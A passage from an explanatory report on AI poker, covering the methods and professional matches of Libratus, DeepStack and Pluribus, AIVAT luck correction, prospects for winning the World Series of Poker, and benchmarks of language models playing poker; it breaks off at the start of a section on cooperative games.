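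In the safe version, the program calculates as if the opponent, with each possible hand, could either continue or take the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. It then looks for a strategy that makes continuing no more attractive than taking that amount, whatever the hand. If the amounts are accurate or too high, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Researchers had worked out safe methods by 2014, but these did worse than unsafe ones in direct matches, partly because they used cautious upper limits for the amounts.

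Libratus used realistic estimates instead. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe how it followed a detailed blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the number of possible situations is manageable, and usually began calculating afresh at the third. From there it treated every hand separately. If an opponent bet an amount that was not in its plan, it solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included. In tests on a smaller poker game, this cut exploitability to less than a tenth of what the best rounding method achieved. (Libratus still used the unsafe method once, on first reaching the third round, because it often works well in practice and needs less preparation.)

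Each night during its 2017 match against four professionals, Libratus also filled gaps in its blueprint that their bets had revealed. It chose some of their most common first-round bet sizes that were far from any in the blueprint and calculated responses to them.

DeepStack, which a group from Alberta and Prague developed independently at about the same time, recalculates its strategy before each action instead of storing a complete one. It starts from the current situation and uses two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would have reached this point with each possible hand, given how it has played. The other gives an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. These lists contain enough information about the rest of the game to make the recalculation safe.

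DeepStack also stops calculating before the end of the hand and uses a neural network to estimate the values from there, much as a chess program scores a position. A chess score depends only on the board, but DeepStack's network takes as input the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of every hand for both players, and it returns a separate value for each hand that each player might have. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on the solutions to 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card and 1 million after the first three, without any records of human play. DeepStack reduces a game of about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to a problem with about 10⁷, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability falls as the network's errors shrink and the program calculates for longer, but the proof doesn't apply in actual play, where DeepStack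 considers only a few bet sizes.

ReBeL, the program in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), learns its value estimates by playing against itself and searches ahead during both training and play. DeepMind's AlphaZero does the same for chess and Go, but its method is unsound when information is hidden, because the same record of moves and observations can have more than one value. ReBeL handles this by including the players' beliefs about the hidden information in its description of the situation. It provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. In games with no hidden information, such as chess, it is close to AlphaZero.

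### What changes with six players

These guarantees apply only to two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, no one knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium, and CFR may not converge to one. Even if a player found one, playing it might not help. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks one and takes a place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

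For Pluribus, their six-player program, Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on finding an equilibrium and aimed to beat strong human players consistently. They still computed the blueprint with a form of CFR and improved on it during play.

Pluribus needed a new way to search. Libratus could search only when the rest of the hand was short enough to solve completely. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that searching the first half of a hand that way took too much computation. DeepStack's networks would have needed far more training with more players. Pluribus's search stops partway through the hand and lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This addresses the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example, because a program that always plays rock gets a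 poor score if its opponents can switch to playing mostly paper.

Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents would know to fold, so it bets with a mix of strong and weak hands. This is the same problem the bettor has in the river example, but a real six-player game has far more hands to balance.

Pluribus needed surprisingly little computing power. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on a 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144 to rent at 2019 prices, and it played on two processors. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol. Better algorithms seem to have mattered more than bigger machines for six-player poker.

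Nothing in the mathematics guaranteed that Pluribus would play well, so the evidence that it does is its results against professionals.

### Bluffing without psychology

These programs bluff without any model of fear, confidence or deceit, though people often describe bluffing as a matter of nerve and reading an opponent's face. They bluff because opponents could safely fold whenever a player who never bluffed made a bet. Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus got their core strategies from the rules of the game and self-play, and they found some tactics that differ from human habits. When Cepheus is the dealer, it hardly ever makes the last raise allowed in the first round, even with a pair of aces, whereas some strong players do so with many hands. Pluribus often ends one betting round with a call and then opens the next with a bet, which players generally consider a mistake.

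Pluribus plays the same strategy against everyone, although the Alberta researchers who described Poki in 2002 had expected a strong program to need a model of each opponent. Their expectation was reasonable, since good human players adjust to the people they face, and a program that did the same could win more from weak players. Brown and Sandholm say they left out opponent modeling because the available techniques needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits, and because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can usually be exploited in turn. Libratus did use its opponents' bets, but mainly to repair gaps in its own strategy, and the repairs worked against any opponent.

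A fixed strategy can still win more from weaker players, because they make more mistakes, even though it doesn't try to identify those mistakes. After 2015, visitors to the Cepheus website played millions of hands against it. Bowling and colleagues sorted the regular players into five skill groups based on some of their hands, then measured results on the rest. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest. Probably few of these visitors were professionals.

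The main obstacle in poker was computing a balanced strategy for a very large game, not reading people. Researchers overcame it with CFR, re-solving and learned value estimates, and Pluribus shows that these methods can work even in games where no one has proved that they should. The skills people use to do a task are therefore a poor basis for forecasting what a machine will need.

But the methods need complete rules and an exact score at the end of every hand, so that a program can learn by playing billions of hands against itself. A bank cannot simulate realistic callers from a set of rules.

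## Has AI shown that it could win the World Series of Poker?

No program has won a World Series of Poker event, so the claim that one could is based on matches that researchers arranged against professionals. Luck has a large effect on short matches, so each win rate should be reported with its standard error, which is the typical difference between the measured win rate and the true one due to chance. As a rule of thumb, a win rate less than two standard errors from zero could easily be luck.

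### The matches

Polaris, the University of Alberta's program for limit hold'em, played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in July 2007. They played four matches of 500 hands with duplicate dealing, in which each professional receives the cards that the program holds against the other, so good cards help both sides equally. The professionals won two matches, lost one and drew one. In 2008 a stronger version met a team of professionals in Las Vegas and won three matches, lost two and drew one.

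AI lost the first big no-limit match. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 heads-up hands against four professionals, who shared $100,000 for taking part. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that Claudico lost more than nine big blinds per hundred hands (over 90 mbb per hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, but even over that many hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

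DeepStack's developers recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play online in late 2016. The program won 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, about two thirds of what a player loses by folding every hand. The opposition probably accounts for some of that margin, since many of the players did not specialise in the two-player game, the top prize was only 5,000 Canadian dollars, and just 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they had been asked to play. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

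In January 2017 Libratus played four specialists, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, for 30,000 hands each over 20 days. The players competed for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. Libratus won 147 mbb per hand overall, with a standard error of about 40. All four players lost, with Les losing 293 mbb per hand and Kim losing 29. The standard error for a single player was about 80, so Kim's result is consistent with a tie. Kim also played the 2020 program ReBeL and lost 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

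Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus at six-player tables in two formats. In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars. The professionals knew which seat was Pluribus but knew each other only by aliases. They shared $50,000, with each earning $0.40 to $1.60 a hand depending on results. They played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, so they earned $72 to $288 an hour, which is decent pay but far less than they could win or lose in their usual games. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with a standard error of 25. A program with no edge would do that well about 3% of the time.

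In the second format, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series Main Event in 2000, played 5,000 hands each. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus doesn't adjust its play to its opponents. The two men lost an average of 32 mbb per hand.

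A third professional, Linus Loeliger, finished his 5,000 hands too late to be included in the published paper. Many people consider him the best six-player no-limit cash player in the world. Facebook AI (2019) reported that he lost 5 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 10, so he may be as good as Pluribus or slightly better.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
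|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 professionals, heads-up | 80,000 | below −90 | about half the margin |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, heads-up | 44,852 | 486 (corrected for luck) | under 25 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists, heads-up | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 (corrected for luck) | 25 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Elias and Ferguson, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 (corrected for luck) | 15 |
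| Pluribus, 2019 | Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 (corrected for luck) | 10 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Dong Kim, heads-up | 7,500 | 165 | 69 |

### Why luck swamps skill

The standard error of an average win rate depends on how much a single hand's result varies and on how many hands the players play:

standard error = σ ÷ √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of one hand's result and n is the number of hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives an uncorrected standard error of 88 mbb for Pluribus's 10,000 hands against five professionals. Since √10,000 is 100, σ was about 8,800 mbb, or 8.8 big blinds.

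A very good player might have an edge of 50 mbb per hand over strong opposition. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is larger than that edge, and the better player will be behind about 28% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 25 mbb, half the edge, takes (8,800 ÷ 25)² hands, or about 124,000. At 180 hands an hour, that is almost 700 hours of play. Researchers can rarely get elite players to play that long, so they look for ways to remove luck from the score.

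### What the AIVAT correction does

Burch and his colleagues at Alberta designed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", for this purpose. Suppose the last card is about to be dealt with 100 big blinds in the pot and no betting left, and the program will win with 80% of the possible cards. Its position is worth 80 big blinds on average, but it will collect either 100 or nothing. AIVAT subtracts the position's value after the card from its value before the card, and adds the difference to the result. A win scores 100 + (80 − 100) = 80 and a loss scores 0 + (80 − 0) = 80, so the luck of that card doesn't affect the score.

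In most real situations nobody knows the exact values, so AIVAT uses estimates. Bad estimates do not bias its results, but they make the scores vary more than good ones would. Suppose the program values a win at 60 instead of 100. It then values the position at 0.8 × 60 = 48 before the card is dealt, so the correction is −12 after a win and +48 after a loss. The scores become 88 and 48, and their average is still correct at 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 48 = 80.

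This works because the probability of each card is known. A program also knows how likely it was to choose each of its own bets, so AIVAT can correct for those random choices too. AIVAT can also average over the other hands the program might have held, because opponents who couldn't see its cards would have acted the same. It can't do either for people, because the exact probabilities with which they bluff are unknown. Brown and Sandholm could therefore estimate how Pluribus did against the group, but could not say with any confidence which of the professionals played best.

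In a test on a million hands of no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, enough to reach the same certainty with about a tenth as many hands. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it did better still in DeepStack's evaluation. DeepStack's margin was a little over four standard errors from zero before the correction and more than 20 after it.

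Kim and Sandholm report that, before the AIVAT correction, Pluribus was losing 70 mbb per hand to the five professionals and finished the 10,000 hands about 700 big blinds down. After the correction, the result was a win of 48 mbb per hand. This reversal is less suspicious than it sounds, since the two figures are only 1.3 standard errors of the uncorrected result apart. But the main evidence that Pluribus beat a table of professionals depends on trusting the correction.

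AIVAT can be abused by choosing its value estimates after seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm did this and could produce whatever result they wanted. With one set of estimates, every player at the table won more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With others, they could "prove" that each player had won and also that the same player had lost. The estimates must therefore be fixed before the match. Kim and Sandholm say that Pluribus's results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, but Sandholm is not a neutral judge because he helped build Pluribus.

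Outsiders can't easily check Pluribus's win rate of about 48 mbb, because the public hand records omit the probabilities with which it chose its actions. Correcting only for the luck of the cards, Kim and Sandholm got estimates between −22 and −98 mbb, with standard errors of 75 to 99. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm or contradict a win rate of 48. Even the fully corrected win rate is sensitive to a few hands. The professionals played 13 more than planned, and Brown and Sandholm note that including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9.

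### Did Pluribus reach the milestone?

The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked which of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey had been reached. He reports that all three judges agreed that Pluribus had met the poker milestone in 2019, since it had beaten professionals, including a World Series champion.

There are good arguments for that ruling. The milestone requires only that a program play "well enough to win", and the Main Event, the tournament most people mean by the World Series of Poker, is no-limit hold'em. Most of its entrants are weaker than the professionals Pluribus faced. Those professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses, and Pluribus's results did not decline over that time. This matters because people have sometimes lost to a new program at first in other games and then learned to beat it.

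Beating a champion is weaker evidence than it seems. Facebook AI says the opponents included two Main Event winners, Ferguson and Greg Merson, the 2012 champion. Ferguson lost 25 mbb per hand with a standard error of 20, so his loss could easily be chance, and Merson's individual result is unknown. The evidence that the AI beat the professionals as a group is much stronger. Facebook AI used "superhuman" to mean winning in the long run against opponents who include elite professionals. Loeliger's near-tie leaves open whether the AI meets the stricter standard of being better than the best person alive.

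A tournament also differs from these matches because players' stacks carry over from hand to hand. Pluribus began every hand with 100 big blinds, because resetting the chips let the researchers treat each hand as a separate sample. A tournament player may have 300 big blinds one day and 12 the next, and the best strategy at 12 is very different from the best strategy at 100. Nothing suggests that handling this needs a new method, though. Pluribus's blueprint strategy took little computing power to produce, and a laboratory could calculate others for different stack sizes.

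Prize money is a subtler problem, because Pluribus learned to play for chips. Suppose three equally skilled players are left with 1,000 chips each, and the prizes are $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. Each player's position is worth a third of the total, or $33,333. One player bets everything and another must decide whether to call. If the caller wins, they have two thirds of the chips. The independent chip model, the usual way to value tournament chips, assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips, so the caller's position would be worth ⅔ × $50,000 + ⅓ × $30,000 = $43,333. If they lose, they get $20,000. They need to win 57% of the time to break even, whereas in a cash game, ignoring the blinds, they would need 50%. Pluribus would therefore make calls like this too often.

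That objection has less force here because the milestone is winning the title, not the most money. Winning the hand raises the caller's chance of finishing first from a third to two thirds, and losing it ends that chance, so the caller again breaks even with a 50% chance of winning the hand. Under this model, a program that maximizes its expected chips also maximizes its chance of finishing first. But the model ignores differences in skill, and a strong player may do better to avoid a close gamble and wait for weaker opponents to make mistakes.

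Weak opponents may matter more. The Main Event draws thousands of amateurs, and a professional can win chips from them by noticing who folds too much or never folds. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so it might win those chips more slowly than a person who set out to exploit the amateurs, though none of the matches tested this.

The survey asks when a task becomes feasible, whether or not anyone has done it. By that standard, the judges were probably right about 2019, since the remaining steps look like engineering. Under a stricter standard that requires a demonstration of a program playing tournaments at the required level, Pluribus did not reach the milestone, because it never played a tournament.

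### After Pluribus

Researchers had little reason to run that test. Noam Brown told Scientific American in *Humans Fold* that they were going to "close the books on poker now", and AI researchers largely turned to other games. Most of the visible progress since then has come from companies selling solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies for players to study.

Some of these products now cover the parts of tournament play that the matches left out. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a July 2026 update to a leading product. (PLO is pot-limit Omaha, a relative of hold'em with four private cards and a cap on bets.) Users can enter a tournament's prizes and stack sizes, which the solver takes into account after the flop as well as before it. They can also set an opponent to make a particular mistake, such as raising too rarely, and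 the solver finds the strategy that exploits it. Eight ready-made opponents include a "maniac" and a "calling station", a player who calls too much. The company says its solutions for the final betting round are within 0.1% of the pot of being unexploitable, and that its hold'em solver has become three to six times faster.

Pitt's article seems partly promotional, and it reports no matches against professionals. A solver's user also has to supply the opponent's habits, which a tournament player must work out from a few hands, often against a stranger who will soon move to another table. But software that anyone can subscribe to now handles both payouts and exploitable opponents, so it is hard to argue that a large laboratory couldn't build a strong tournament program within a year.

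Elias said after his match that Pluribus's main strength was mixing its choices at random, which people try to do but mostly can't. Professionals have since had years to study near-equilibrium play with solvers, so a win over the best players of 2019 doesn't guarantee the same margin over those of 2026.

### Could a program prove it by entering?

Even a very strong program would be unlikely to win the Main Event in any one year, so entering one is a poor test of its ability. The 2026 event had more than 9,000 entrants, so an average entrant had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of winning. A program 20 times likelier to win than that would have a chance of 20 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.2%.

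If a program's chance of winning each year is p, its chance of winning at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This program would have about a 2% chance of winning at least once in ten years. It would need about 310 years to have an even chance, assuming the field stayed the same size. We would learn almost nothing if it entered for 50 years and never won, because a program that good would have about an 89% chance of never winning in that time.

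We would learn little more from an AI winning the Main Event, since the winner is usually not one of the best few players in the world. A title is therefore weak evidence that a player is elite. Ferguson's six World Series wins are better evidence of his skill than his 2000 championship alone.

The World Series includes many smaller tournaments, and the milestone isn't tied to a particular one. In an event with 500 entrants, a program with the same advantage would have a 4% chance of winning, and 17 such events would give it an even chance of winning at least one. Smaller events with higher entry fees tend to attract stronger players, so its advantage there would probably be smaller. If any event counts, a program could win one within a year or two, but so could a good human professional. The milestone therefore has to be judged from win rates over many hands, with luck removed as far as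 possible, or from thousands of complete online tournaments.

### Poker at a live table

World Series players compete in person and can watch each other. Metaculus's *When will a robot poker player win a significant live (not online) competition?* (2019) opened four months before the Pluribus results came out. Its 81 forecasters put the date at March 2030, so they evidently did not think that beating professionals online had settled the question. Part of the delay may have little to do with playing strength, since somebody has to build a machine that handles cards and chips, persuade an organiser to admit it, and enter it in enough events to get lucky.

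A machine at the table would have no face to read, which should help it, but whether it could read other people's faces is a separate question. Dagens PS's *Ny AI avslöjar om du bluffar* (2026), a Swedish account of a Wired report, describes a tool that ESPN used during parts of its 2026 World Series coverage. Luke Geel, an AI engineer who works for the US Air Force, built the tool, which tracked players' blinking, eye movements, posture and handling of chips and tried to judge whether a player had a strong hand, was waiting for a card or was bluffing.

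Professionals were sceptical. Michael Gagliano, who had played against Pluribus in 2019, watched every second of the broadcasts for patterns in his opponents and found little he could use. Professionals also pointed out that a player may look confident because they overrate their hand, or nervous because of the stakes rather than the cards. Shaun Deeb, twice the World Series player of the year, said cameras miss most signals, including leg movements, breathing, pulse and what people say. Only a small share of entrants sat at the three filmed tables, and only for a limited time, so the system had few examples of any one person. ESPN stopped using the tool before the final table and gave no reason.

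The people raising these objections depend partly on reading opponents for their living, and Deeb said he would bet on his own side against the AI. But the burden of proof is on those who claim the tool works, and Dagens PS gives no figures for its accuracy. Such figures would also need a baseline. In the river example from the poker theory above, a balanced player who bets the size of the pot is bluffing one time in three, so a program that always answers "not bluffing" would be right about two thirds of the time without using any information about the player.

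## How well do general-purpose language models play poker?

Researchers built Libratus, DeepStack and Pluribus to play poker, while language models such as GPT-5 and Claude have learned poker strategy only from the books and forums in their training text.

No language model seems to have played a published match against top professionals, so the evidence comes from games against programs. Some researchers have every model play the same strong program, which puts all the models on one scale. Others have models play only each other. The resulting ranking can't show how the models compare with people, because even a weak player can rank first if the others are weaker.

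### Against a strong fixed opponent

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for GTO Wizard, had language models from five companies each play 5,000 heads-up hands against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. The program learned a near-equilibrium strategy by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it recalculates that strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. The company calls its program superhuman, which is plausible, but the evidence it gives is a win over another program, not over people.

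Each model read a description of its cards, the chips and the betting, then replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. The models had no calculator or other tools. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The benchmark corrects for luck with AIVAT, which makes 5,000 hands about as informative as 50,000 uncorrected ones.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, against the same opponent in April and May 2026, with similarly basic instructions. The table combines both sets of results with those of some deliberately simple players.

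| Player | Win rate (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3, longest reasoning | −160 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4, longest reasoning | −178 | 37 |
| GPT-5.3, shorter reasoning | −182 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 | 49 |
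| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 | 69 |
| Grok 4 | −600 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | −609 | 76 |
| *Folds whenever possible* | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −1,079 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 | 153 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −2,410 | 134 |
| *Acts at random* | −2,849 | 151 |

Every model lost. Grok 4 and GPT-4o did no better, within the margin of error, than a player who folds at every opportunity. (Provost and colleagues also give GPT-4o's loss as 649 in a second table, which doesn't change this result.) GPT-4, released in 2023, lost about twice as much as that player, and GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost only a quarter as much.

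Differences among the leading models are much less certain. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.3 by 28 mbb, while Claude Opus 4.7 trailed it by 10 and GPT-5.4 by 18. All three gaps could easily be chance, although Li and colleagues see a paradox in some newer or more capable models doing worse than GPT-5.3.

Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are far below their program, but they report no results for human players. The nearest comparison is with professionals who played earlier programs: four specialists lost 147 mbb per hand to Libratus, and Dong Kim lost 165 to ReBeL. GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI by about the same amount, so if GTO Wizard AI is at least as strong as those programs, the best models may be closer to professionals than their losses suggest. This comparison is loose, because a win rate against one opponent doesn't reliably predict the win rate against another.

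The benchmark may also overstate how well the models play, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents and so exploits only plays that lose money against an equilibrium strategy. In the river example, the bettor wins the same amount against a balanced caller however often she bluffs, so the benchmark would miss a habit of bluffing too much or too little that an observant opponent could exploit. Provost and colleagues think language models have many such habits. A professional who noticed them might win more from the models than GTO Wizard AI does.

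### When models play only each other

Google DeepMind and the data-science competition website Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a heads-up poker tournament for eight models, to run from 2 to 4 February 2026 with commentary by well-known professionals. A short knockout tournament is mostly for show, so the useful evidence comes from the much larger round robin that Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyzed in their paper *Game Arena*.

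In the round robin, each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, for a total of 900,000. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the models swapping seats the second time. They also divided each match into blocks of 100 hands, during which a model could read the full record of earlier hands, including its opponent's cards. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 466 mbb per hand, and was the only model to beat all nine opponents. It was followed by o3 at 297 and Grok 4 at 271. GPT-5 mini lost 949 mbb per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every time.

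Grok 4's results show that these win rates can be misleading. It came third in Game Arena but lost 600 mbb per hand to GTO Wizard AI. Gemini 3 Pro came eighth in Game Arena, losing 152 mbb per hand, yet lost only half as much as Grok 4 to GTO Wizard AI. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, but the main reason is probably that Grok 4 won a lot from weak opponents in Game Arena. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of the nine models.

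The models' styles also suggest that most were far from equilibrium. All of them were instructed to play equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent, but GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money into the pot in 96% of hands, and Gemini 3 Pro in 55%. Adapting to different opponents could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest Game Arena results, with poker data on 28 models up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its rating is 439 points above the weakest model's, so it should win about 93% of their 100-hand matches. GPT-6 Astra is probably a better poker player than GPT-5.5, but we can't tell from the ratings how it would do against GTO Wizard AI or a professional.

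Other contests put more than two models at a table, and luck is a bigger problem there because the samples are smaller.

- Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but GPT-5.1 had finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5. A single model's final chip count varied widely when the organisers changed only the shuffles.
- *Poker Arena* (2026), a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, ran 50 tournaments with seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips and came first 14 times, when chance alone would give each model about seven wins. But it ranked only fifth on the average of nine measured skills, such as choosing bet sizes. Either luck still affected the chip totals or some of the nine skills matter little for winning.
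- PokerBattle.ai, a five-day online cash game in 2025, had nine models play about 3,800 hands each. As van der Hoeven, in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, reports, o3 made the largest profit, $36,691. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, so the winners' profits came largely from one very weak player.

### Where the mistakes come from

Some of the errors are basic. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. GPT-4 once miscounted three fives among the shared cards as five and concluded that the hand would end in a tie.

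Arithmetic seems to be a smaller problem. In one hand, GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades and faced a raise to 2.25 big blinds. It had already put in one big blind, so calling would add 1.25 and bring the pot to 4.5. It correctly calculated that it needed about a 28% chance of winning, but misidentified its cards as being of the same suit.

A deeper problem is that language models tend to base their play on the hand they hold, whereas a strong program accounts for every hand it could hold. Provost and colleagues compared how the models and GTO Wizard AI played each possible starting hand. When the opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best cards and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised.

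The same habit makes it hard to mix actions at the right frequencies. The bettor in the river example should bluff with half of her worthless hands. A model considering one such hand on its own would find that betting and checking have the same expected value, so it has no reason to prefer either. If its reasoning leads it to bluff once, it will probably bluff the next time too. Provost and colleagues found that the models mixed their actions much less than the researchers' own program did.

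Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the PokerBattle.ai hands, found that the models rarely made deliberate bluffs and that many of their apparent bluffs came from misreading their cards. They still expected their opponents to bluff, and called bets for that reason. She also found that they changed their play drastically after seeing only a few of an opponent's hands. Longer memory does not reliably solve this, since *Poker Arena* found that memory carried over between sessions helped some models and hurt others.

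More thinking time might help a little but is unlikely to close the gap. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes and cost about 38 cents per hand on average. DeepStack, which used a method designed for hidden information, needed only seconds per decision.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation. Language models can explain the relevant ideas well when asked about them separately, but a real decision involves several at once. For example, the shared cards may favour a bet while the opponent's earlier actions favour a check, and a model often follows the wrong one.

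### Adding rules, a solver or code

Li and colleagues tested this idea by having ordinary code do some of the model's work. The code reads the cards and the betting, sorts the situation into one of about 60 patterns and 23 types of hand, and finds the relevant advice in a library written by experienced players. It also limits how much betting each type of hand can justify and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions to choose from.

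| Model | Win rate alone (mbb per hand) | Win rate with rules (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |
| No model, rules only | n/a | −132 |

The rules alone did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either by 75 mbb per hand. That difference is more than two standard errors in both comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, because the standard error of its result with the rules is 64 mbb per hand.

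Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as expert-level poker "without training or solvers". The models still lost, and they can be compared with a known program only indirectly, through Slumbot's loss of 194 mbb per hand to the same opponent. Nobody consulted a solver during play, but the people who wrote the rules had studied equilibrium strategy for years. The result does support the view that language models have more poker knowledge than they apply in play.

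Li and colleagues mention ToolPoker, a system that lets a language model query a solver for the equilibrium action in limit hold'em. A model that copied a strong solver's choice at every decision would play about as well as the solver, but the skill would come from the solver.

A model could also write a poker program instead of playing. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write such programs, with five rounds of revision, and entered them in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best, but the programs played only each other, so the tournament does not show whether any of them was strong.

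### The match against Tom Dwan

On 3 June 2026, dev.fun, a company that stages public competitions between AI agents, opened a $50,000 poker tournament. Like the ICML paper, the tournament is called Poker Arena, but the two are separate. According to dev.fun's press release *Hobbyist coders take on PhD labs with AI Agents squaring off* (2026), the best agents would play Tom Dwan, a famous high-stakes professional, at the end of the month, and his rival Daniel Cates would also take part.

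There seems to be no public report that the match took place. In late July, dev.fun's guide for entrants, *The Sandbox*, still offered the strongest agents a seat against the two men. That suggests the match had not happened by then, unless the page was out of date.

The press release, from a company promoting its own contest, also says that more than 30,000 agents registered and that they played 1.2 million hands in the first week. Even if those figures are right, each agent played at most about 240 hands on average at six-player tables, far too few to identify the best. In a separate part of the contest, agents play a fixed opponent, but dev.fun's *The benchmark lane* describes a score based on raw winnings over 500 hands in the first season and 5,000 in the second. If results vary as much as they did for Pluribus, the standard error after 500 hands is almost 400 mbb per hand.

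A win over Dwan would have been weak evidence of how well language models play poker, because dev.fun let entrants use solvers. The winning agent might have been a conventional poker program with a language model attached.

### Two dates for one milestone

A forecast of when AI will beat professionals at poker depends on whether it means a program built for the game or a general system. Purpose-built programs beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019. No general system had publicly done so by late 2026, and in the latest available tests the best ones still lost clearly to a purpose-built program. The gap is therefore at least seven years for the six-player game and more than nine for heads-up.

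The survey's poker milestone allows either a specialised program or a general-purpose model. In 2016 most respondents probably had a specialised program in mind, but by October 2023 some may have been thinking of ChatGPT, which could help explain why respondents still gave future dates for poker.

The two dates may move closer together as language models get better at programming. The methods behind Libratus and Pluribus are public, and Pluribus needed little computing power. A general system that could write and run such a program without help could reasonably be said to have reached the milestone, even if it still played badly without the program. No model in these tests had the time and computing power to try this.

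## How have AI systems done in games that require talk, teamwork or deceit?

A program that learned poker by playing copies of itself can bet in ways no person would, and this doesn't hurt its results because its opponents aren't trying to work with it. Partners and allies need to understand each other, so researchers have had to change their methods for games that involve cooperation. Few of the resulting programs have faced the best human players.

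### Why self-play can fail with a human partner

Suppose two players who cannot talk each press one of three buttons. Both receive the number of points in the table.

| | Partner presses A | Partner presses B | Partner presses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You press A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
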